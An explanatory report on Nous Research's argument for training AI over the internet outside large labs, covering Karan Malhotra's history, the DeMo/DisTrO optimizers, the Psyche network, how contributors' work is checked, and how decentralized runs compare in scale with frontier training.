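# Karan Malhotra and Nous Research's Case for Decentralized AI Training

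## Who is Karan Malhotra, and why does he want AI trained outside the large labs?

Karan Malhotra is a co-founder and the Head of Behavior of Nous Research, an American company that publishes AI models anyone can download, run and modify. The company has also built software for training such models on computers that are far apart and connected over the ordinary internet. Most powerful AI is trained in large data centres controlled by a few companies. Malhotra and his colleagues think this gives these companies too much power, and they propose training over the internet as part of the solution.

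### From a chat group to a company

Malhotra came to AI as a hobbyist. He began by retraining GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write like Edgar Allan Poe and H. P. Lovecraft, he said in *Data synthesis for SOTA LLMs* (2024), an interview on the podcast Practical AI. OpenAI had published GPT-2 but not its successor, GPT-3, so Malhotra and others who had enjoyed customising the older model looked for substitutes. They turned first to volunteer communities and then, in 2023, to Llama, a family of language models from Meta. "We wouldn't be here without Meta," he told the hosts.

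The first Hermes model built on the work of a Stanford group, which had trained Llama on short instructions and answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Malhotra wanted to use only answers from the stronger GPT-4. A programmer who goes by Teknium was already collecting the same kind of data, so they combined what they had, which Malhotra estimated at 50,000 to 100,000 examples. They released the result under the name Nous Research, after the Greek word for intellect. Nous was just the two of them at first, but strangers asked to join, and a private Discord group grew to about 40 volunteers, who often did not know one another's real names. Malhotra told Practical AI that he had not worked on Hermes since that first version and credited the later ones to Teknium.

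*Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (Schwartz, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports that Malhotra dates the volunteer group to 2022. He founded the company in 2023 with Teknium, Jeffrey Quesnelle and Shivani Mitra, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026). By early 2024 it had raised $5.2 million. In April 2025 Paradigm, a venture capital firm that specialises in cryptocurrency, supplied nearly all of a $50 million round. The round's $1 billion valuation was unusual because it applied to a digital token that Nous had not yet launched.

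In its latest round, in October 2026, Nous raised $90 million from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund, according to *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026). The Wall Street Journal put the company's value at $1.5 billion; Nous gave no figure. Nous described the money as funding "AI that serves the people", but its stated use is a business version of Hermes Agent. That program, released in February 2026, carries out tasks using whichever model the user picks. Dillon Rolnick, now the chief executive, wrote the funding note.

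Nous Research mentioned infrastructure for "distributed, unbiased training" in the first lines of an earlier mission statement. Its current home page opens with Hermes Agent, but the company still says there that control of strong AI systems belongs with "the many rather than the privileged few".

### The terms of the argument

A language model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, it learns from a vast body of text. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour, for instance through examples of good answers. Two hobbyists made the first Hermes by post-training Llama, a model whose pretraining Meta had paid for. They could do so because they had Llama's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers so that anyone can run and alter the model.

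Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and usually one of the most expensive to train.

Much of the political argument for decentralized training depends on how it differs from distributed training. In distributed training, one organisation controls training across several distant sites, so a large company could link its own data centres this way without giving up any power. Decentralized training uses computers that many parties contribute, ideally with no central coordinator, though existing projects only partly meet that ideal.

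Nous uses the terms loosely. In a product list, it calls Psyche, its network for training over the internet, "a distributed training network". Nous said in *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* that it would screen the first contributors of computing power and open the network to everyone over time. Schwartz reported that Malhotra's colleagues planned to start with people who had access to data centres, even though the method also works on consumer hardware.

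### The case in five steps

Interviews and company texts together yield an argument with five steps, though only some of the words are Malhotra's:

1. Whoever trains a powerful model decides what values it has and who may use it.
2. Training costs so much, and needs so many chips in one place, that only a few firms can do it.
3. Nobody, whether company or government, should have exclusive control of such a technology.
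4. People who pool their computers can train powerful models too.
5. If they do, power over AI becomes less concentrated.

Malhotra's own experience supports the opening claim, because OpenAI's decision about GPT-3 determined what he could do with it. When he explained Hermes to Practical AI in February 2024, he said that training on GPT-4's answers passed on much of its knowledge but not necessarily its refusals, which left the new model "more freedom of thought" on topics that OpenAI's might reject. He also described ways to train or steer a model to refuse more, take on an attitude, or become more or less political, and he presented these as ordinary settings that somebody has to choose.

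Nous has given more than one answer about whose values a model should have. According to a summary by the podcast network TWiT, Quesnelle thinks alignment (training a model to behave as intended) should not become a cover for censorship or a hidden agenda. Nous advertised its Hermes 4 models as "neutrally aligned", and its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* set the user's own values as the standard. In November 2026, the company trained a model towards values that Nous itself had chosen.

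That model was Arete-27B, and it provides the best evidence that a trainer can set a model's outlook. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), an unsigned Nous Research post, describes how the company post-trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, to "reinforce Western values". Nous staff wrote 803 test prompts on subjects such as freedom of expression, surveillance and democracy. Another model, Grok 4.7, judged whether each answer adopted the Chinese state's account as its own, and had to quote the offending phrase. Qwen adopted that account in 22% of its answers and Arete in 0.9%. Arete also stated more of the relevant facts, scoring 2.98 out of 5 against Qwen's 2.32.

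Nous designed both the model and the test, so the exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, but the choice of prompts can't easily explain a drop from 22% to under 1%. The result also complicates the claim it supports. Alibaba did the pretraining, and Nous, a much smaller company, then changed the model's answers on these subjects, which suggests that when weights are open, whoever trained the model last has much of the power over its values.

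Quesnelle put the cost problem most plainly in September 2024, when he explained in *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024) that Nous could not make its own equivalent of Meta's next model because it did not have 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia processors that large developers were then using. Malhotra had made the same complaint on a smaller scale. He told Practical AI that he and his fellow volunteers were "GPU poor", working on laptops or on one or two gaming cards, and that in the early days they could not even fine-tune a model of 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), let alone pretrain one. The chips need to be in one place because of the volume of data they exchange during training, which DisTrO, Nous's family of training algorithms, is an attempt to reduce.

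### Who should hold the keys?

The fullest argument against exclusive control is in Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics*, also listed on the company's blog as *From Black Box to Glass House*. It dates from the months before the American presidential election of November 2024. It names no author, and nothing ties it to Malhotra in particular. *Open Source AI Ethics* asks readers on the left whether they would want Donald Trump in control of powerful AI, and readers on the right whether they would want Kamala Harris to determine what counts as misinformation. Power changes hands every four or eight years, so even people who trust the present government cannot know who will next hold the "exclusive keys to superintelligence".

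The writers also criticize companies in the essay. They say that the larger a company is, the more closely it already works with politicians, so asking the state to restrain it achieves little. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which leading firms shape the rules of their industry and shut out competitors. And they doubt that anyone can keep AI secure, citing a hack of OpenAI's internal messaging system, the leak of a model from the French company Mistral, and 32,000 security breaches that American federal agencies reported in 2023.

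The election question is a strong objection to a single controller but a weaker one to several rivals, and several companies in more than one country train powerful models today. The point about leaks conflicts with the rest of the essay, because if secrets always get out, exclusive control cannot last long and there is less reason to fear it. Distrust of any one holder could also be a reason for stronger courts, competition law or public oversight. The essay relies on regulatory capture to rule those out, but asserts it more than it demonstrates it. It also accuses some critics of open source of having a personal interest in restricting it. That is fair to ask about, but Nous has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

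Malhotra's own remarks on power are milder and concern access more than governments. In the 2024 interview he summed up the group's aim as "take the power back, run the model yourself, do everything at home". He wanted everyone to have language models and be able to automate their lives with them, and he called Nous one of many groups with that outlook. He thought there was still much to solve in small models before anyone went to a trillion parameters. He described this political aim before Nous had announced DisTrO, and he did not mention pooled training.

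By April 2025, Nous wanted people around the world to contribute idle computers to a shared training run and be paid through a blockchain. Malhotra told Schwartz that this was the only way to make "such a massive training run and such a democratic thing possible". He said open source and cryptocurrency share an ethos of total transparency and the importance of the individual, "treating people as a node in themselves". A node here is one participating machine or group of machines.

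"Democratic" here refers to who may take part. Malhotra did not tell Fortune that contributors would vote on what the model learns, and lending a processor is different from choosing the training data. If whoever trains a model decides its values, it matters a great deal whether that is the crowd that supplies the machines or the small team that designs the training.

Others state the expected political result more directly than he does. The unsigned essay calls decentralized AI and distributed training "a prudent counterbalance" to abuse of power. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, an announcement by the software partner LambdaClass, presents Psyche as a way to move control away from a few central actors. *Machine Learning Engineer, Evals*, a Nous Research job advertisement, more ambitiously promises to "outpace closed tech-giants". These are aims, and the results depend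 on how strong a model the pooled machines can produce and on who runs the network.

### Why not just use open weights?

Someone could accept all the worries about concentration and still see no need for pooled training. Meta, Alibaba and others already publish the weights of capable models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these models, and Arete shows how far a small company can alter one. If the goal is to spread access, open weights seem to achieve it without requiring strangers to connect their computers.

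In 2024, Quesnelle asked, "What if we don't get Llama 4?" Meta had no obligation to publish its next model. If it stopped, he said, the closed developers would keep improving and the open community would be "dead in the water". He said the community did have many enthusiasts who would gladly contribute their processors, but they had only the internet to connect them, and DisTrO grew out of that problem.

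The reply is persuasive because published weights, though very hard to take back, become outdated, and post-training cannot turn an old model into a new frontier one. A community that only post-trains depends on others being willing to keep paying for pretraining and giving away the resulting models.

Quesnelle's worry has been less accurate as a forecast so far. Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025. The same year Nvidia greatly expanded its own programme of open models, with more than 500 technical staff, according to the newsletter Interconnects, which also reported that open models clearly benefit Nvidia's business. By November 2026 Nous Research was calling Chinese open-weight models "among the strongest available" and thanking Alibaba for the raw material. The supply of open models has therefore continued, though from different companies. Nous still depends on other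 companies' pretraining, having built its first model on an American company's and Arete on a Chinese company's. Quesnelle's worry now looks like a reason to prepare in case the releases stop. How much preparation is justified depends on how likely that is, and commercial motives like Nvidia's give some reason to expect more releases for as long as those motives last.

The Arete post makes a separate argument for having more trainers. The company claims that frontier labs "all share a remarkably similar worldview", and that as people hand more fact-finding and judgment to AI agents, systems with the same outlook may "fail in a correlated way". Many models could make the same mistake, and consulting a second one would not catch it. This argument addresses a weakness in the election question, because several competing labs offer little protection if their models all err together. An outlook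 can also affect work unrelated to politics. The post cites studies in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when the work appeared to be for an American organisation.

But the remedy in the post is for companies like Nous to post-train open weights in varied ways, which doesn't depend on pooled compute. A thousand contributors to one training run still produce one model with one outlook. Arete itself is an awkward example of variety. On Nous's test, the models from Mistral, Google and Nvidia adopted the Chinese state's account in 0.3% to 0.6% of answers, and the new training brought a model with a much higher rate down to nearly the same level.

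## How do DisTrO and Psyche train one model over the internet?

Computers that train a model together must exchange a lot of data to keep their copies of it almost identical. DisTrO reduces the amount of data they exchange, and Psyche coordinates machines that belong to different owners.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

During pretraining, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model. The simplest one moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new text.

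Each training step uses only a small sample of text, so single gradients are noisy. Most optimizers therefore keep a running total of past gradients, called momentum, in which the older ones gradually fade. According to LambdaClass' primer *Introducing DeMo*, momentum keeps training moving in a direction it has followed for a while and prevents sudden turns. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, also adjusts the step size for each parameter.

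Developers usually spread this work over many GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the text. The GPUs then average their gradients, an operation called all-reduce, and each makes the same change to its copy of the model.

Averaging the gradients is the slow part because a gradient has one number for every parameter in the model. For a model of about 1.2 billion parameters, each GPU has to send roughly 2.4 gigabytes at every step. That would take 32 minutes on a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second. A modest training run has more than 20,000 steps, so the uploads alone would take about a year and a half.

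### DeMo, step by step

DisTrO grew out of a published algorithm called DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum Optimization. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma, 2024) describes the original version. Bowen Peng works with Quesnelle at Nous. Diederik Kingma, a co-founder of OpenAI, contributed as an independent researcher before he joined Anthropic. Three more researchers joined them for an expanded version, *DeMo* (Peng, Chen and colleagues), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Malhotra is not an author of either paper.

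At each training step, every node does the following:

1. It computes a gradient *g* from its own text and adds it to its own momentum *m*: **m ← βm + g**. The factor β is slightly below 1 (0.999 in the main experiments), which makes old gradients fade. The nodes do not average their gradients.
2. It cuts the momentum into chunks, for instance squares of 64 × 64 numbers.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each chunk. This rewrites the 4,096 numbers as 4,096 coefficients, each giving the strength of one fixed wave pattern. The step loses nothing, since the reverse transform recovers the original numbers.
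4. It picks the *k* largest coefficients in each chunk and sends them to the other nodes, along with their positions.
5. It turns those coefficients back into ordinary numbers, *q*, and subtracts them from its momentum: **m ← m − q**.
6. It combines what all the nodes sent into a shared update *Q* and changes the parameters *x*: **x ← x − η·sign(Q)**. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Taking only the sign means that every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down.

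The subtraction in step 5 lets the node send so little without losing the rest. Suppose, ignoring the fading, that a node can send one coefficient per step, and each new gradient adds 5 to coefficient A and 2 to coefficient B. Without subtraction, A reaches 5, 10 and 15 over three steps while B reaches 2, 4 and 6, so the node always sends A and never B. With subtraction, A returns to zero each time the node sends it. By the third step A is 5 and B is 6, so the node sends B. Small but persistent signals are therefore delayed rather than lost. In the expanded paper, Peng and colleagues varied how much of the sent part a node subtracts, from none to all of it, and concluded that subtraction plays a critical role.

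It is less clear why the cosine transform helps. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the company's description of Psyche, compares the transform to JPEG, which shrinks photographs by storing the strongest waves and dropping faint ones. This works because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The original DeMo paper assumed that neighbouring momentum values are similar too. It offered this as one of three unproved conjectures and admitted that "a large leap of faith was needed".

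The expanded paper casts some doubt on that explanation. Peng and colleagues found that the cosine transform clearly beat no transform, but a random transform did about as well as the cosine one, even though it makes no use of similarity between neighbours. Their newer explanation is that any such mixing spreads each update over many parameters, whereas without it a few would change a lot and the rest not at all. They also added a proof that DeMo converges under standard assumptions. The proof's error bound includes a term for the coefficients that nodes leave out, which is zero when they send everything.

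### What the experiments found

For the main experiments, Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma used OLMo, an openly published training framework, to train models of about 300 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words). They used 64 H100 chips and compared DeMo with AdamW at its default settings. The table gives their results for chunks of 64 × 64. HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and PIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

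| Model and optimizer | Sent per GPU per step | Saving | Final loss (lower is better) | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M, AdamW | 636.9 MB | – | 2.98 | 35% | 46% | 65% |
| 300M, DeMo, k = 32 | 29.9 MB | 21× | 2.87 | 37% | 46% | 67% |
| 300M, DeMo, k = 8 | 7.49 MB | 85× | 2.88 | 38% | 47% | 67% |
| 300M, DeMo, k = 1 | 0.93 MB | 685× | 2.97 | 35% | 45% | 65% |
| 1.2B, AdamW | 2,416.6 MB | – | 2.73 | 43% | 51% | 68% |
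| 1.2B, DeMo, k = 8 | 27.58 MB | 88× | 2.64 | 47% | 52% | 69% |
| 1.2B, DeMo, k = 1 | 3.44 MB | 703× | 2.76 | 41% | 52% | 69% |

At k = 8, a node in the 300M run keeps one coefficient in 512, but its traffic falls only by a factor of 85, probably because each kept coefficient takes about six times as much space as an ordinary gradient value. The totals are consistent with 2 bytes per gradient value and about 12 per kept coefficient. PyTorch, the software library the published code uses, normally stores a position in 8 bytes and a value in 4, which would account for the 12. If this inference is right, the messages could have been smaller, because a position among 4,096 needs only 12 bits.

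DeMo's lower loss partly reflects a weak baseline. In the expanded paper, Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW extensively on a 300M-parameter model in a shorter run, and DeMo then did worse than AdamW after the same number of updates. It did beat DiLoCo, another low-traffic method, at similar levels of compression. DeMo seems to learn a little less per step in exchange for far less traffic, a tradeoff that is worthwhile on a slow network but not inside a data centre.

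Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, who have no stated tie to Nous, tested the idea separately. In *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model for 10,000 steps on two machines with four accelerators each. DeMo's way of choosing coefficients gave the best results, ahead of random choice and ordinary AdamW. In a translation task, though, random choice did best. Random choice also halves the traffic for the same number of values, since nodes that share a random seed don't need to send positions.

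### From 85 times to 10,000 times

Nous had announced much larger savings three months before the DeMo paper. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle et al., 2024) claimed a reduction of "four to five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Peng and Quesnelle wrote it with Dillon Rolnick, Ari Lotter, Umer Adil and Esteban La Rocca.

The one full experiment in that report cut the data each GPU received per step by a factor of 857, from 74.4 GB to 86.8 MB. The team trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on 105 billion tokens with 32 H100s. The final loss was 2.373, against 2.449 with AdamW, though the run took 19.8 hours instead of 17.1. The report's higher figures, 1,000 to 3,000 times in pretraining and up to 10,000 times in post-training, came from preliminary tests. Even the highest of these only reaches the bottom of the range in the abstract. By December 2024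 the project's page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Distributed Training Over-The-Internet*, gave the reduction as "three to four orders of magnitude", and a month later Nous Research advertised 1,000 to 10,000 times when it announced Psyche.

Different settings probably explain much of the gap between 85 and 857. In the August experiment, each node sent 2.8 MB per step to each of the others, close to the 3.44 MB that DeMo sends at k = 1 for a model of similar size. The August version also used a different method, which combined DisTrO with AdamW. Nous did not publish that method with the report, and in December the project page still listed the full DisTrO paper and code as "coming soon", so the rest of the gap is hard to explain.

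The 857 figure also overstates how much DisTrO reduced the data each GPU receives. The 74.4 GB baseline equals 31 gradients of 2.4 GB, as though each GPU had to download one from every other GPU. An efficient all-reduce adds gradients together as they pass between GPUs, so each GPU receives the equivalent of about two gradients, however many GPUs take part. Compared with that, DisTrO cut the received data by a factor of about 50.

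For a network open to the world, the amount each node must download matters more than the headline ratio. Nodes in DeMo pick different coefficients, so each one has to download those of all the others. With the 64 GPUs of the main experiment and k = 8, each would receive about 470 MB per step for the smaller model, not much less than the model's full gradient of 637 MB. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that downloads grow with the number of workers, and write that DeMo is mainly for a small number of distant computing centres, each of which can use ordinary methods internally and count as one "large worker". Training on idle machines lent by people around the world, as Malhotra envisions, is a much harder case.

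The August report gives transfer times for a home connection that downloads at 100 megabits per second and uploads at 10. With 32 nodes, downloading takes 6.94 seconds per step and uploading takes 2.24, while the GPUs in the experiment needed less than 3 seconds for a whole step. The upload figure assumes that a dedicated server passes each node's data on to the rest. If each node had to send its 2.8 MB to 31 others itself, uploading would take over a minute.

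Memory is another limit. From and colleagues point out that DeMo assumes the whole model fits on each accelerator, which rules out most large language models. Their variant, FlexDeMo, splits the model among the accelerators of one machine and uses DeMo only between machines, but a contributor would still need a machine with enough memory for the entire model.

### How Psyche runs a training session

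Psyche organises the training run, which an optimizer alone does not do. A coordinator program on Solana, a public blockchain, keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next and supplies the random numbers that determine who trains on which data. The participants' nodes, called clients, do the training. They send their results directly to one another, so the bulky data never goes through the blockchain.

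Psyche divides a run into epochs, which are blocks of, say, 500 training steps. The coordinator waits until enough clients have connected. They then download the current model from one another or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and start training. At the end of the epoch, some clients save a copy of the model, and others can join or leave, so owners can withdraw their machines at short notice when better-paid work comes along. If a client crashes during an epoch, the others report it, the coordinator drops it, and the network trains again on that client's share of the data.

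At each step the coordinator also picks some clients as witnesses. Each witness uses a Bloom filter, a compact summary that occasionally lists something as present when it is not, to record which results have arrived, and sends it to the coordinator. If too few witnesses agree, the run pauses. Their agreement shows that clients delivered their results, but not that they computed them honestly.

Nous Research describes two changes to DeMo in Psyche. The first, overlap, lets a client start its next step while results from the last one are still being sent, so at step 2 it applies the updates from step 0. The company argues that messages grow more slowly than the model, so for large models the communication would fit entirely within the computing time. The DeMo measurements don't support this when k is fixed. At k = 8, DeMo's traffic grew 3.7 times between the smaller and the larger model, while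 the full gradient grew 3.8 times. A larger model might tolerate a smaller k, but at k = 1 only the larger model fell slightly behind AdamW.

The second change is to send only the sign of each chosen coefficient, plus its position. Nous reports that the size of a coefficient carries almost no useful information and that leaving it out shrinks messages more than threefold. A study by From and colleagues also found that sending only signs improved training with every method it tested for choosing values.

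Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes runs that Solana contracts coordinate "with no human intermediary". That is accurate for the scheduling, but the post also says that Nous chooses the datasets and the models to train.

### Paying strangers, and checking their work

Malhotra gave Schwartz two reasons for using a blockchain. First, he wanted people to see lending their idle computers "less as a donation but more as a transaction". Second, he said the crypto layer was necessary to discourage data poisoning, in which someone in an open network sends back results that teach the model something harmful. He said it would let Nous "perform this in a safe way". He conceded that AI researchers distrust crypto, where he saw "a lot of room for grift", and said his own team had hesitated to use it before their research made distributed training workable.

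The payment argument is reasonable. Few people will run a GPU for weeks out of goodwill, and a blockchain can pay strangers in many countries without a contract for each. The security argument is weaker. Blockchains have Byzantine fault tolerance, which means they keep working even if some participants are faulty or dishonest. This protects the record of who submitted what, but it doesn't show whether an update came from the assigned text, from poisoned text or from no training at all. Payment also adds a motive to cheat, because faking a result takes less computing than producing a real one. A system can withhold rewards from cheats only if it can identify them, and Schwartz reported doubts about whether Nous could fully prevent poisoning while remaining as efficient as a single data centre.

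Nous Research was more cautious than Malhotra in its technical description, writing that it had a theoretical model for verification but that "a practical implementation is still an open problem". The obvious check is to have a second node repeat some of the work and compare the answers. This isn't simple, because honest nodes don't always get identical answers.

The first reason is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits but perform billions of such additions, and even two chips of the same type may do them in a different order. The second reason is that DisTrO leaves each node with its own leftover momentum, so a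 coefficient that just makes the top *k* on one node may just miss it on another.

A checker therefore has to decide how much difference is acceptable. Nous proposed combining several measures, including how much two nodes' chosen positions overlap and how much their values differ in total, because an attacker could fool any single measure. The limits have to be loose enough that the network doesn't reject honest nodes, but if they are too loose, an attacker could push the model slightly in the same direction at every step without ever failing a check. The company said it still had to study how much influence such an attacker could gain.

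*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a system built on DeMo that scales all participants' updates to the same size before combining them, so nobody can dominate by sending huge numbers. Psyche's use of signs should have a similar effect, but neither measure stops a node from pushing the model in the wrong direction. During Psyche's first test phase, the practical safeguard was Nous's screening of contributors. That undercuts Malhotra's claim, because the safety came from Nous knowing who was taking part, which a permissionless network gives up.

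Nous does not appear to have announced a working solution since. The clearest progress elsewhere is in inference, or running a finished model. Gensyn, a company that makes tools for AI developers, offers software that produces the same output for the same model and input across supported hardware, with a receipt that anyone can check. This removes the rounding problem for inference but does not verify training updates. It could still help with reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into running the model.

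## Can this reach the frontier, and would it spread power if it did?

Nous has used DisTrO publicly for two pretraining runs and one large post-training run. All three were tiny compared with frontier training runs, and the most ambitious stopped early.

### What Nous has trained

In December 2024, Nous Research pretrained a 15-billion-parameter model in what it calls the first public test run of DisTrO. VentureBeat reported that Oracle, Lambda Labs, Crusoe Cloud, Northern Data Group and the Andromeda Cluster supplied the hardware. The machines were at several sites in the United States and Europe, and Nous streamed the run's progress on a website. VentureBeat wrote that success would prove that developers could train "frontier-class" models without superclusters. That claim was generous, since the model was small for its time and the contributors were mostly cloud companies with data-centre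 chips.

For its next and far more ambitious run, Nous set out in 2025 to pretrain Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. Most of the text was to come from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, and the rest from FineWeb's multilingual companion and a collection of computer code.

A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, because each parameter takes about two operations per token to make the prediction and four more to compute the gradient. For Consilience, this gives 6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

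The run ended far short of that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the largest decentralized pretraining runs, including Consilience, between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. By the same formula, the top of that range is 2.5 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a rival project, lists the published Consilience model at 1.2 trillion tokens, which is 6% of the plan and works out to about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

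Lidin and colleagues also tested the model, and it did badly. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, trained with less than a third as much compute, beat it on all seven tests. DisTrO may not be the cause, because Nous Research had chosen broad data over collections that raise test scores and had planned no final training stage on better text for the first version. Still, Consilience provides no evidence that pooled machines can pretrain a strong model.

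Nous Research described the change as a move "from provability to performance". It said the run had verified that training over internet connections works at a significant size and called the run the largest distributed pretraining run ever, but did not mention the 20 trillion tokens. Psyche would now train several models in parallel, including small experiments to find the best mix of data, and would post-train a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

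Little public information has appeared since then. On Hugging Face, the Psyche Foundation last updated a 40-billion-parameter Consilience model in August 2025, and the models it posted afterwards have 4 billion parameters. The latest Psyche announcement in a May 2026 copy of Nous Research's forum index is from October 2025. Nous does not appear to have announced another pretraining run of Consilience's size, though Psyche may be running work that Nous doesn't advertise. Dina reported that Nous's new funding is for Hermes Agent.

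### The same model, trained twice

The best test of Psyche so far is Hermes 4.3, which Nous Research trained twice from the same ByteDance base model, once on a conventional central cluster with AdamW and once with DisTrO on 24 Psyche nodes, spread across data centres and connected over the open internet. Nous reported that the Psyche version did better on a set of standard tests. The nodes together processed 144,000 tokens per second, and all their communication fitted inside the computing time, so the slow links did not slow the training. Nous published both versions, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

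This is good evidence that a company can post-train a useful model over the internet without losing quality. It can't show that DisTrO is the better optimizer, because Nous changed the optimizer and the network at the same time and reported one run of each setup. The difference could come from settings that suited one optimizer better, or from luck. In the DeMo experiments, AdamW looked weak until the researchers tuned it. The nodes were in data centres, so the result is weak evidence about home computers, and ByteDance had already done the expensive pretraining.

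For a model of 36 billion parameters, the training speed of 144,000 tokens per second works out to about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, the full Consilience plan would have taken nearly five years.

### Is bandwidth the limit?

Epoch AI considered slow connections and the difficulty of gathering enough chips as separate obstacles to frontier-scale training. It was optimistic that slow connections would not rule it out, even though training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years if participants exchanged full gradients over home internet connections.

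DisTrO's main rival is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. DeMo sends a little at every step, whereas DiLoCo sends a lot but rarely. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) sets out the basic method. Each of *M* nodes starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains its own copy for many steps, ending at θₘ. The nodes then average how far their copies have moved:

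**Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ)**

A second optimizer uses Δ as if it were a gradient to update the shared model, and the cycle repeats. According to Epoch AI, nodes can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of nodes. Going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a central cluster.

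The startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, with 100 steps between exchanges. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B by combining DiLoCo's approach with one much like DeMo's. Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the 64 largest values in every chunk of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This made the messages 146 times smaller than full gradients. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the network was computing 94.5% of the time.

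A third family of methods splits the model itself, so that each node holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next node. Participants therefore don't need room for the whole model, as they do with DeMo. As a model gets wider, the traffic between nodes grows in proportion to the width, while the computation grows with the square of the width, so training a wider model involves relatively less waiting for the network.

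Epoch AI concluded that these techniques leave room for much larger runs, though nobody has yet tested many of them together or at scale.

### Who has enough chips?

Epoch AI was more doubtful about the chips. In December 2025 it estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training compute had recently grown 5-fold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five and a half years.

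To judge whether the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and well below today's frontier. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier model when Epoch AI was writing.

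The Bitcoin comparison applies only to money, since mining machines can't train language models. It is also too favorable to decentralized training, because anyone can check a Bitcoin miner's answer almost instantly, while a training update can't be checked that quickly. Folding@home may better indicate how much computing power volunteers would donate, and it suggests the total would fall short of the frontier. Epoch AI itself didn't expect decentralized runs to catch up in scale this decade.

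The runs since then make that conclusion seem more likely to be right. The table gives the sizes of the main runs, with compute calculated by the same formula.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
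| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone the software admitted, mostly with consumer GPUs |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Not yet open to the public |

If decentralized training had grown 20-fold a year, its largest run would have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest run in the table, used less than a twentieth of that, and it was already under way when Epoch AI published its estimate. If frontier training grew fivefold again in 2026, the gap with the frontier has widened to several thousandfold. The trend has stalled for now, though a single large run could restore it.

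Orion-100B has the most parameters and by far the least training. Cruz's *Orion-100B* presents it as a test of whether the system works at that size. Macrocosmos, the company behind it, trained the model for about two days on 48 GPUs in five American data centres, then stopped to save money. At the speed it reached, matching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take almost four years.

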